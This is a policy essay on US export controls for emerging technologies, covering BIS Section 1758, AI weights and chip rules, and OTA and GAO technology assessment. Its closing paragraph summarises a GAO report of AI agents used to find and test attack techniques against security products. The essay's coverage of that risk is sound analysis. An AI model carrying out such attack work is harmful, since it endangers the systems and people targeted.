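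Pentagon managers told the inspectors that they were cancelling the 2008 instruction and would instead direct staff to two binding lists, the Commerce Control List and the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items. Congress had originally wanted Pentagon experts to tell Commerce what to control, but now the Pentagon would use Commerce's list as a guide to what was critical. This approach works for an official reviewing a licence application, but it is much less help in finding a dangerous technology that nobody controls yet.

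A senior Pentagon policy official told the inspectors that events drive additions to the Munitions List. Agencies discuss a technology once it has become important enough to need their attention and they have enough information to justify listing it. The Militarily Critical Technologies List, by contrast, was supposed to change every two years regardless of events.

Reviewing every field on a fixed schedule means spending money on fields where little has changed, and the Pentagon missed both its four-year target and the two-year target that replaced it. Information security and information systems, two of the fastest-moving fields, each got only one full update in six years. But event-driven reviews depend on somebody noticing the event. They also have to wait for good information, which officials lack at the early stage that worried Collingridge. A schedule at least requires someone to check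 fields where little seems to be happening, and to leave a dated record of the check.

The programme had drafted a compromise in 2010. Approved contributors would have updated individual entries as information came in, and users could have seen what had changed and why. The programme lacked the money to do most of this. In 2018, when Congress required the government to identify emerging technologies for export control, it also ordered the Pentagon to make another list of critical technologies. HSToday reported that some military officials thought the earlier efforts had been too broad to guide protection.

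### Nobody scored the forecasts

The auditors checked whether the lists were current and whether anyone used them, but not whether the experts had chosen the right technologies. The companion list would have been the better one to score because it contained predictions. An auditor could have scored an old edition as Simpson and colleagues scored the British health-scanning centre. The delays that GAO criticised would have helped. Five-year predictions in a section last revised in 1999 could be checked by 2004, and the biological and biomedical sections still dated from 1999 when GAO returned in 2013.

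There are only hints of how the lists would have scored. Commerce's complaint about items that needed no control suggests false alarms on the main list, although some of those items may have been critical when the experts first listed them. Army research officials told GAO in 2006 that the companion list's assessments rarely agreed with those of their own specialists. The Office of Naval Research, which might have been able to judge whose assessments were better, had not heard of the list.

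## The record of the US search for emerging technologies since 2018

In August 2018, three years after the Pentagon tried to give up its list, Congress used Section 1758 to give the Commerce Department a similar task with more legal force. Congress wanted the results to be used for screening foreign investment as well as for export control. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explained that some foreign investors must notify the government before buying into an American company that works on a listed technology. If a technology is not on the list, the officials who screen foreign investment have to find deals involving it themselves.

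### From 14 fields to "Section 1758 technologies"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its search with a notice in November 2018 that listed 14 fields and 45 examples within them. Artificial intelligence had eleven examples, more than any other field, ranging from expert systems to "AI chipsets". Examples in other fields included smart dust, functional textiles and mobile electric power. BIS asked the public to suggest candidate technologies and to advise on how to define an emerging technology, what criteria to apply and which sources to use. It allowed 30 days for replies.

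Companies, academics and other experts sent 246 responses. Some were specific. Rafaelof mentions respondents who wanted end-use controls on certain high-end AI chips, which would restrict sales according to the buyer's planned use. BIS began recruiting for its Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee in August 2018, but the committee, with 19 members from industry and universities, did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020. By June 2021 it had met three times, and BIS had not commissioned a separate report from it on dual-use technologies.

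In June 2020 BIS published controls on what it called emerging technologies, which were 24 ingredients for chemical weapons and a type of single-use chamber for growing microbes. The Australia Group had agreed to control these items that February, and Rafaelof pointed out that they did not seem directly related to any of the 14 fields. BIS apparently used "emerging" to mean new to the control list, since a chemical ingredient would not ordinarily count as an emerging technology.

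Two months later BIS turned to "foundational" technologies, the other category named in the statute. This time it offered no examples and asked the public how to define the term. It suggested that the term might cover items already on the control list that deserved stricter treatment. It received 54 comments, and by June 2021 it had published nothing more on the subject.

In April 2022, more than three years after receiving 246 comments, BIS was still short of candidates. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, spoke to the advisory committee that month. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Having Trouble' Identifying Specific Emerging Tech, Official Says* reported that she found the suggestions received so far far too broad to turn into regulations. She was "not quite at the stage of begging" but expected to be there soon, and asked members who could not name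 specific technologies to name people who could. Her remarks are unusually direct evidence for the ignorance explanation.

In May 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies and began to call both "Section 1758 technologies". According to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*, BIS said that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls. Its example was four marine toxins, which looked foundational because they occur in nature but also emerging because turning them into weapons would take new methods of synthesis and purification. The statute defines neither term and does not require BIS to treat the two groups differently.

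The change made administrative sense, but it somewhat weakened Congress's trust in BIS. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, feared that foundational technologies would now go uncontrolled. He also recalled that in 2018 lawmakers had dropped a plan to screen American joint ventures abroad in return for the Commerce Department taking on the duty to identify emerging and foundational technologies.

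### What the government has controlled

By late November 2026, the table published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contained 47 Section 1758 controls. BIS does not say which of them came from the 2018 notice, so the last column below is a judgement based on the wording.

| Date of rule | What it covers | Entries | Where allies agreed | Link to the 2018 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Microwave transistors, software for recovering from electromagnetic pulses, post-quantum cryptography, deep-water acoustic equipment, air-launch platforms for spacecraft | 5 | Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2018 | Weak |
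| January 2020 | Software for training AI to analyse geospatial imagery | 1 | No agreement; expired January 2023 | Strong (AI) |
| June 2020 | 24 chemical weapon ingredients, single-use cultivation chambers | 25 | Australia Group, February 2020 | Weak |
| October 2020 | Machine tools that also print in 3D, software for advanced chip masks, wafer-polishing know-how, tools for extracting data from locked devices, police monitoring software, sub-orbital craft | 6 | Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2019 | Partial |
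| October 2021 | Software for DNA assemblers and synthesizers | 1 | Australia Group | Strong (biotechnology) |
| August 2022 | Two semiconductor materials, software for designing advanced chips, pressure gain combustion for engines | 4 | Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2021 | Partial |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | 4 | Australia Group | Weak |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers | 1 | Australia Group | Strong (biotechnology) |

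The total of 47 entries makes the search look more productive than it was, because BIS added more than half of them on a single day in June 2020. If the 24 chemicals count as one item and the four toxins as another, the total falls to 21.

Every control still in force went through one of two allied groups. The United States belongs to both and may have proposed many of the items, but BIS names only the group that agreed to each control, not the country that proposed it. BIS acted publicly before the allied group did on only seven entries: the imagery software, the DNA software, the four toxins and the peptide synthesizers. For the other 40, the earliest public record is the allied decision.

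The 2018 comments could not have been the source of the first batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later recorded that Wassenaar members agreed on those controls at their December 2018 meeting, only weeks after BIS had published its notice. Finding and describing a candidate technology is the slow part. Once allies agree, BIS acts fairly quickly, and it published the three Wassenaar batches five, ten and eight months after the meetings that approved them.

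Some of the most important American technology controls of the period are missing from the table. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it revised the rules a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives China's military modernisation and surveillance as the reasons. In September 2024 BIS added controls on quantum computers, tools for making advanced semiconductors and equipment for printing metal parts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. In January 2025 it tightened controls on certain instruments for analysing cells and proteins, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025).

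The 2024 rule shows how arbitrary the count can be. Several allies had adopted matching controls, but the formal groups had not. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Section 1758 when it promised to seek the groups' agreement, yet it does not count the rule among its Section 1758 controls. Anyone who judges American policy by the 47 entries will therefore miss quantum computers, one of the 45 examples in 2018.

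Other candidates have stalled, at least in public. BIS asked for comments on controlling brain-computer interfaces in October 2021 (Visual Compliance, *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls*, 2021), but five years later the table listed no control on them. In June 2026 BIS sent the White House a new rule called "Critical Technologies Controls". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) found the official description too vague to show what the rule would cover. By late November the table still had no entry newer than the peptide synthesizers.

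### An advisory committee on $27,498 a year

BIS looks for candidate technologies through comments, outreach, advisory committees and other agencies. In *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a presentation by BIS division heads Gonzalez and Koren, they explain that a steering committee drawn from several departments then asks how mature a technology is, what military or intelligence uses it has, who makes it abroad and whether a control would be workable. Small groups then study the promising candidates and try to draft a rule. BIS wants all members of the steering committee to submit candidates and considers the intelligence agencies' participation critical.

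The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee is supposed to supply outside expertise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in August 2026, allows up to 50 members, who receive neither pay nor travel expenses, and calls for a meeting at least every 120 days. BIS estimates the annual cost at $27,498, including 0.3 of a staff year, or about 15 weeks of one person's time. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies cost about $2 million a year before 2006, though the figures are not fully comparable because the Pentagon's contractor wrote a large reference work and BIS has its own technology staff. Fifteen weeks of support still leaves little time for research between meetings.

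The previous version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in June 2024, defined the committee's job more clearly and gave it a slightly larger budget.

| | June 2024 charter | August 2026 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum membership | 40, not counting government employees | 50 |
| Security clearance | Able to qualify for Secret, or higher if needed | Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance |
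| Estimated annual cost | $43,367 | $27,498 |
| Staff support | 0.3 staff years | 0.3 staff years |
| Main purpose | Identify technologies "as early as possible in their developmental stages" | Advise on export control policy, including identification |
| Reports | Annual report and plan, plus technology assessments as directed | Annual report and plan |

The 2024 assessments were to name the leading companies, laboratories and universities working on each technology, and the committee's findings had to go into the Commerce Secretary's annual report to Congress. The 2026 charter omits both requirements. It also omits a rule that barred registered foreign agents and representatives of companies under foreign government control, although the new clearance requirement may exclude most of them anyway.

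The higher clearance could make it easier to discuss a specific danger, because officials can show cleared members intelligence about foreign laboratories. But clearances take time, and with rare exceptions only American citizens can hold them, so the requirement excludes many researchers in fields such as AI. Members waiting for a clearance may join only the work their current status allows.

Members from outside government serve "in a representative capacity", speaking for a company, university or industry. Under the 2024 charter, private-sector members present "the views and interests of an entity, organization, or industry". American ethics law does not count representatives as government employees, so they are exempt from the conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules for special government employees, outsiders whom an agency appoints for their independent judgement. A special government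 employee usually has to disclose his or her financial interests and generally needs a waiver to work on a matter that affects them. As a representative, an executive whose company makes chipmaking equipment can advise on controls for that equipment without stepping aside.

This arrangement is defensible if everyone knows whom each member represents and the government also hears from people with other interests. Outsiders can check the first condition only in part. In March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* page listed ten members, down from the 19 who started in 2020. Six worked at universities, including one who was also a company's chief technology officer, and the other four worked at General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. Industry does not dominate the committee by these numbers, but outsiders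 cannot see whose advice prevailed because Congress exempted it from the usual rules on publishing records and transcripts. Lawmakers have proposed rebalancing such committees.

The gaps in expertise may matter as much as the conflicts of interest. Gonzalez and Koren listed advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum and space as the committee's subjects for 2025. None of the ten members had a job title that mentioned biology or quantum physics, and none worked for a leading AI developer or a biotechnology company. Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know, and the web page may have been incomplete.

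Gonzalez and Koren give one example of the committee's work, a review of radiation-hardened chips, which can survive in space. Members concluded that the controls suited chips designed to last but that officials should look again at those on chips with less resistance to radiation. This was useful advice about existing entries on the control list, but the members did not identify a new danger.

BIS also has little spare capacity to follow up advice. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the part of the bureau that reviews licences and writes the rules had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Licence applications rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from roughly 114 per position to 174, and the same staff had also taken on work under Section 1758. The bureau's total budget doubled over the period, but most of the new positions went to enforcement and to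 a separate office for securing technology supply chains.

BIS last produced a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. GAO did not report how many people worked on emerging technologies, so its findings cannot show how much understaffing slowed the search. BIS asked Congress for five more positions for this work in its 2021 budget request, according to Rafaelof.

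### Intrusion software: when industry was right

Industry advice is more than lobbying, and officials can lose out by hearing it too late, as an earlier cyber control shows. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software". They worried about companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against dissidents and journalists.

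The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, and then either take or change data or alter how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The entries covered products for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

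This definition describes spyware well, but it also describes much of what defenders do. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. As in the definition, the exploit gets past a protection and makes the program run instructions from outside. Explaining the exploit to a software company in another country could then count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' networks by breaking into them use similar tools.

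BIS proposed an American version of the control in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, for ordinary security work. Waiting weeks for a licence would have been a serious problem, because attackers can use a flaw until someone fixes it. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the United States sought to renegotiate the control with its partners.

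In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control's wording from communicating with intrusion software to commanding and controlling it. BIS published its own version of the controls in October 2021, nearly eight years after the members first agreed on them, and it took effect in March 2022. By contrast, BIS took at most ten months to adopt each of the three Wassenaar batches under Section 1758.

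The companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but officials did not have to trust them, because anyone with the technical knowledge could compare the definition with an ordinary exploit and see that the critics were right. Claims about lost sales or foreign competitors are much harder to check, because the evidence is usually in a company's own files. The critics' advice also improved the control, which still covered tools for operating spyware. However, the delay left American spyware exports without this particular control for those eight years.

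### AI: software, weights and chips

BIS tried several ways of naming dangerous AI. The first, a short-lived control on geospatial imagery software, covered only software for training one type of neural network, so exporters could tell fairly easily whether it applied to a product, but it left out nearly all other AI.

The second attempt was much more ambitious. In January 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights as part of a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. According to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training used at least 10²⁶ operations. Other laws use similar compute thresholds. Exporters would have needed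 a licence for every country, with some exceptions.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed the entry for weights.

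The repeal does not prove that a control on weights was unworkable. The protests were about the whole rule, most of which concerned chips, and nobody tested the weights entry in practice. But the entry also had weaknesses. BIS could not have told from a file of weights how many operations went into training it, so it would have relied on the developer's figures. A developer could also take a model out of the entry by publishing its weights. Export rules generally do not require a licence for published technology or fundamental research, as the BIS page *Emerging Technologies* explains. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also raises a constitutional doubt, considering it unclear whether weights are speech.

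Chips were easier to name because they are physical goods whose speed engineers can measure. BIS uses total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total of about 15,800. As with the microwave transistors, an exporter can calculate this from a data sheet, and officials do not have to decide which AI capability is dangerous.

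But a precise description of a chip does not determine who may use it. Chinese companies could rent controlled chips in data centres elsewhere, which the November 2026 rule tries to prevent. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Applying this numerical threshold requires information about customers, their parent companies and links between data centres, which only the operators are likely to have.

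The November rule also shows how far AI policy had moved from the process Congress set up in 2018. The rule appeared under BIS's name, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because of an executive order, which probably also explains the altered wording on BIS's list of critical technologies.

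Officials tried a third approach to models in June 2026, after the decision not to enforce the weights control but before its formal repeal. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes a Commerce Department directive that required a licence for any foreign person to access two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Officials who name a product do not have to define a technology, but they must already know which product worries them. Customers were already using these models when the directive was issued.

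### Did the search fail, or were there few good candidates?

Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Rafaelof criticized the delay and said the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not explained how it would choose technologies or use its expert advisers. Meanwhile, companies could keep exporting technologies that BIS might later control. Rafaelof's example was gene editing, where BIS took two years to get from the broad notice to a proposed rule on software.

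The charge of inactivity was exaggerated. Rafaelof's account leaves out eleven Wassenaar controls that BIS had published in May 2019 and October 2020. By BIS's count, it had issued 37 controls when the report appeared. The government also sometimes acted without the missing list. In May 2020 the officials who screen foreign investment blocked a joint venture between Chinese investors and Ekso Bionics, an American maker of robotic exoskeletons, although BIS had no new control on robotics.

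BIS's defenders can also argue that most candidates did not deserve control. Kendler told the advisory committee that BIS did not want to control technology for the sake of it, and Rafaelof accepted that not all of the 45 examples would merit new controls. Under the statute, officials must consider whether a control would slow a technology's spread abroad.

In 2015 BIS staff visited a Chinese manufacturer of plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon, and a factory that used the manufacturer's equipment. They confirmed that China could make comparable machines, so BIS removed the national security control. In 2023 it added controls on newer etching equipment, because only Wassenaar countries made the most precise machines. If BIS had judged itself by the length of its control list, it would have kept the first control even though that control no longer did much good.

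This defence is convincing for technologies such as scheduling software and machine translation, which were far too common to control. It is less convincing for AI chips and quantum computers. Both were on the 2018 list, but the government took almost four years to decide that the chips needed controls and almost six to decide that quantum computers did. Quantum computers may not have been mature enough in 2018 to describe precisely. The delay over chips is harder to excuse, because some of the 2018 respondents had asked for controls on them, and a federal commission on AI gave the same advice in March 2021.

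BIS therefore looks reasonably good at adopting controls that allies have agreed on, and weak at finding candidates through its own public search. We still don't know how many dangerous technologies it missed. The steering committee must have considered and rejected some candidates, but BIS has not published a list of them with reasons. Brain-computer interfaces may be missing from the control list because officials studied them and sensibly decided against a control, or because nobody finished the work.

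## What happened to offices created to give lawmakers early warning

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress from 1972 to 1995. Its founding law made its basic function "to provide early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. OTA had about 200 people, while BIS gives its committee on emerging technology, which has a related job, about 15 weeks of staff support a year. OTA could not put anything on a control list, and its subjects ranged from farming to missile defence. But it had money, expert staff and a procedure for using industry's knowledge without letting industry write the conclusions. It became a respected source of advice, yet it gave up most of its early-warning work within a few years, more because of Congress than because forecasting was difficult.

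### An early-warning idea that Congress changed

Some lawmakers wanted the office because they distrusted the advice they were getting. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995), a history of OTA, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska, who proposed a science office for Congress in August 1963. Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". Those scientists might exaggerate a programme's promise to get it funded, just as firms that advise BIS may play down a danger to avoid a rule. In both cases, the people who know most have a stake in the decision. Bartlett's bill never reached the Senate floor.

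Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, worried about the side effects of technology, especially on the environment. From 1966 he promoted "technology assessment" as a way to foresee them. In the original plan, scientists and engineers from outside government would watch new technologies and alert Congress to harmful ones.

Industry leaders suspected that this meant regulation, and critics called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff made a more serious objection at hearings in 1970, arguing that societies are too complicated for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that Congress should make polluters pay a fee instead. His argument goes further than the Collingridge dilemma, which allows that harms become clear later. A fee is a sensible answer to pollution, which officials can measure while firms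 adjust, but it would be little use against a new weapon.

Daddario replied that the subcommittee had no plan to "regulate every gadget that comes down", and the sponsors began to present the office mainly as a source of information. They also stressed that Congress needed its own experts to match the President's. In the House debate of February 1972, Marvin Esch, a Michigan Republican, promised that the office would not control anything or even make recommendations.

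An amendment by Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, probably mattered more than these promises. The bill gave the office an 11-member board with only four members of Congress. Brooks expected the President to influence the other seven, so he persuaded the House to fill the board entirely with members of Congress. After negotiations with the Senate, the board had six members from each chamber, divided equally between the parties. The outside experts who were supposed to raise the alarm served on an advisory council instead.

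### Who chose the subjects

The law still left room for early warning, because studies could be started by the director in consultation with the board, as well as requested by committee chairs or the board itself. The board discouraged the director from doing this from the beginning. At the first joint meeting of the advisory council and the board, in January 1974, council members started to suggest subjects. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who had championed the bill, warned them that Congress "would immediately rebel" if the office appeared to make policy.

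The first study was about generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, proposed it because drug manufacturers and government experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony. The board approved the study without the council, which was not due to meet for another month. This was a reasonable use of independent experts, but the study addressed a dispute that had already reached Congress. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, resigned in 1975, which Kunkle attributes to the council's loss of influence.

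Russell Peterson, who succeeded Daddario as director, tried to revive the original idea. He drew up a "priorities list" of subjects that the office itself thought worth studying, and wanted more advice from citizens' groups such as the Sierra Club. According to Kunkle, the board disliked this bid for autonomy, and Peterson left after barely a year. The next director, John Gibbons, took over in 1979, stayed for 14 years, and introduced an annual survey of what committees needed.

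The contrast is suggestive, but Peterson also inherited an office in trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how, in 1977, a newspaper columnist accused Kennedy of taking over the agency, the board's Republican vice chair quit, and appropriators cut the budget. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. A director with a more modest agenda might have struggled too.

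The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) understandably drifted from giving early warnings to answering committees' requests. A chair who requested a study had a reason to read it and defend OTA's budget. An unrequested warning had no such sponsor, and it could annoy the chair whose committee was responsible for the subject. OTA's board was made up of the lawmakers it served, so the office had little protection if it told them something they did not want to hear. The theories discussed earlier attribute late naming to officials who lack knowledge or fear complaints from industry, but OTA's staff could have been knowledgeable and unafraid and still not been allowed to choose what to study.

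The claim that a freer office would have caught more dangers is plausible but untested. One way to test it would be to compare the subjects on Peterson's list with the studies that committees requested in the same years, and see which set contained more of the technologies that later caused harm, but Kunkle does not reproduce the list.

### Using industry's experts without giving them control

Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, an archive that the office published when it closed, describes how a study worked:

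1. A committee chair sent a request, usually with the support of the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. Staff checked that the office could do the work and that interest was broad and bipartisan.
3. The director sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.
4. Staff appointed an advisory panel for the study and gathered evidence through surveys, site visits, workshops and contractors.
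5. Staff wrote a draft, which colleagues and outside experts reviewed.
6. The director approved the report, and the board reviewed it again before release.

A full assessment took one to two years. The committee that had asked for it received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could read the report too.

The advisory panels at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) brought together experts and people with a stake in the outcome, including industry representatives. Each panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA deliberately chose members who disagreed and did not ask them to reach a consensus. Its own staff wrote the report and took full responsibility for the conclusions.

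The Pentagon's working groups decided by consensus which technologies to list as militarily critical. Any member of such a group can hold out against an entry, or support one entry in exchange for support on another. Panellists at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could do neither, although they could influence a study by supplying the facts. Like OTA, the Bureau of Industry and Security makes the final decision itself, but its committee deliberates in confidence. OTA published its reports, so a company's competitors and critics could see which arguments the staff had accepted.

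The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank and critic of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), broadly agreed with OTA's account of its own methods. In 1984 it compared OTA's quality controls favourably with those of other congressional agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The paper also said that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive branch.

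The law also gave OTA some protection against information asymmetry by requiring executive agencies to supply information on request and letting the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. But it barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. If a company and its critics disagreed about what a machine could do, the staff could read the evidence and question both sides but not test the machine.

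### Respected, slow and easy to close

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its budget rose from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in 1995. Admirers in both parties called its work balanced and authoritative. Even Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill that closed it, said it had "done a good job".

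The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as opponents, was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The office tried to help sooner through briefings, testimony and short memoranda, although critics in its early years had complained that it produced too many short analyses.

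The complaint about slowness makes sense for an office that answers requests, because a two-year study requested when a bill is already moving will miss the vote. An early-warning office could take two years over a report and still be in time if it started before the committee knew it needed one. Congress let committees choose the subjects for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but kept the long studies, so OTA started late and worked slowly.

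Critics also accused the office of bias. The main dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a critical paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. Three outside analysts whom Gibbons asked to check the paper advised against withdrawing it, though the Heritage Foundation considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage also accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the initiative, and was particularly concerned about work that the board had not requested or reviewed.

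Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended OTA, saying it had simply recognised that the technology would not work as claimed. According to Kunkle, the office largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. But the Federation of American Scientists says the refusal helped OTA earn trust, and cites a 1988 headline that called it a "nonpartisan player". Both could be right, since the office may have kept its reputation partly by avoiding contentious subjects.

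Richard Sclove made a different criticism in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Drawing on a 2004 European review that treated OTA as the "classical" model, he argued that no assessment can be fully objective, because somebody has to decide which effects are relevant. He also said that OTA sometimes failed to foresee the combined effects of seemingly unrelated technologies, one of the few complaints about what the office missed rather than when it published or whose side it took. Several European parliaments, including those of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, have their own assessment offices.

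Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to cut spending. They argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of other agencies, especially GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' questions. Walker said that OTA would have to do shorter studies to survive. Kunkle, writing before the decision was made, argued that if OTA complied and merely supplied timely information, it would look like a copy of the Research Service, but if it claimed a more independent role, it would offend the new majority. Congress cut off OTA's funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

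The Federation of American Scientists attributes OTA's closure to a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress had ever used the office. That would explain why Congress closed it so easily, but so would budget politics. The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work is easier to check, because we know what those agencies did next. Congress turned to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO did not begin its first technology assessment until seven years after OTA closed, and it published only 16 between 2002 and early 2020. If other agencies had been doing the same work, they would hardly have left such a gap.

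### The successor at GAO

Mosher had argued in 1972 that GAO was the wrong place for this work because it examined programmes "after the water is over the dam". Thirty years later Congress gave GAO the job, starting with a $500,000 trial. The first assessment, in November 2002, covered biometric technology for border control, a subject three senators had requested.

In 2018 Congress ordered the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government works, to review the scientific advice available to lawmakers. The review, published in 2019, found that Congress was becoming less able to absorb advice as it needed more. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The review recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service, and adding a congressional science adviser whose office would scan for future issues. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Panel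 member Michael McCord explained that Congress had declined to revive the office for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether it would sustain a revived one.

GAO set up a larger science and technology team in January 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 people that year to a projected 175 in 2025, nearly the size of OTA. By February 2025 it had published 32 assessments and 53 "Spotlights", two-page summaries that typically take three months to produce. The team also audits federal science programmes and comments on draft bills, sometimes within 24 hours.

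The team often starts assessments on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees will need. This is close to what Peterson wanted, and GAO has done it without obvious opposition from Congress. One reason may be that the assessments are a small part of a large agency whose audits lawmakers value. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told senators that requests and legal mandates take up at least 95% of GAO's resources. That leaves at most 5% for everything GAO chooses to study, including subjects unrelated to technology.

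The science team's growth may also be over. Brown, the acting head of GAO, asked for enough money to support 3,210 staff across the agency, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees had left in a first round of early retirements and buyouts, and that Brown described the information technology group as "particularly hard hit". Neither source gives a separate figure for the science team.

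### How early were the studies?

Lawmakers can consider a report early if it arrives before a vote, but someone trying to prevent harm needs it before the technology spreads. The table compares several studies with earlier events that had drawn attention to the same subjects.

| Subject | Published | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence (OTA) | 1984 | Reagan had announced the programme in 1983 |
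| Quantum computing and communications (GAO) | 2021 | BIS had named quantum computing as a candidate for control in 2018 |
| Generative AI, two assessments (GAO) | 2024 | OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Gene editing, in a paper on future technologies (GAO) | November 2024 | BIS had proposed a related control on software about four years earlier |
| Neural implants, in a second such paper (GAO) | April 2026 | BIS had asked about controls on brain-computer interfaces in October 2021 |
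| AI in cyberattacks and defence (GAO) | November 2026 | Attackers had used AI in the ways described in February and June 2026 |

In every case somebody else had drawn attention to the subject first. Seven studies out of hundreds are too few to show what was typical, and a study has not necessarily failed because it wasn't the first. The missile defence paper appeared about a year after Reagan's announcement but before most of the spending, and the United States never built the shield he described. The quantum assessment appeared about three years before BIS controlled quantum computers, which gave lawmakers time to learn about them, though there is no evidence that it influenced BIS's decision.

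The two papers on future technologies are more disappointing, because GAO created the series to look further ahead. They appeared about 17 months apart and covered three subjects each. BIS had already asked the public about controls related to two of the six, so the papers came late as early warnings of danger. A parliamentary office can still add to a subject that an export office has raised, for example by examining its effects on patients or workers.

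The newest AI study, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), is the closest to the problem of dangerous capabilities. It describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords in a widespread campaign. It also describes a malware laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new attack techniques, tested them against security products and reported the results. According to the study, the use of agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help is an emerging trend.

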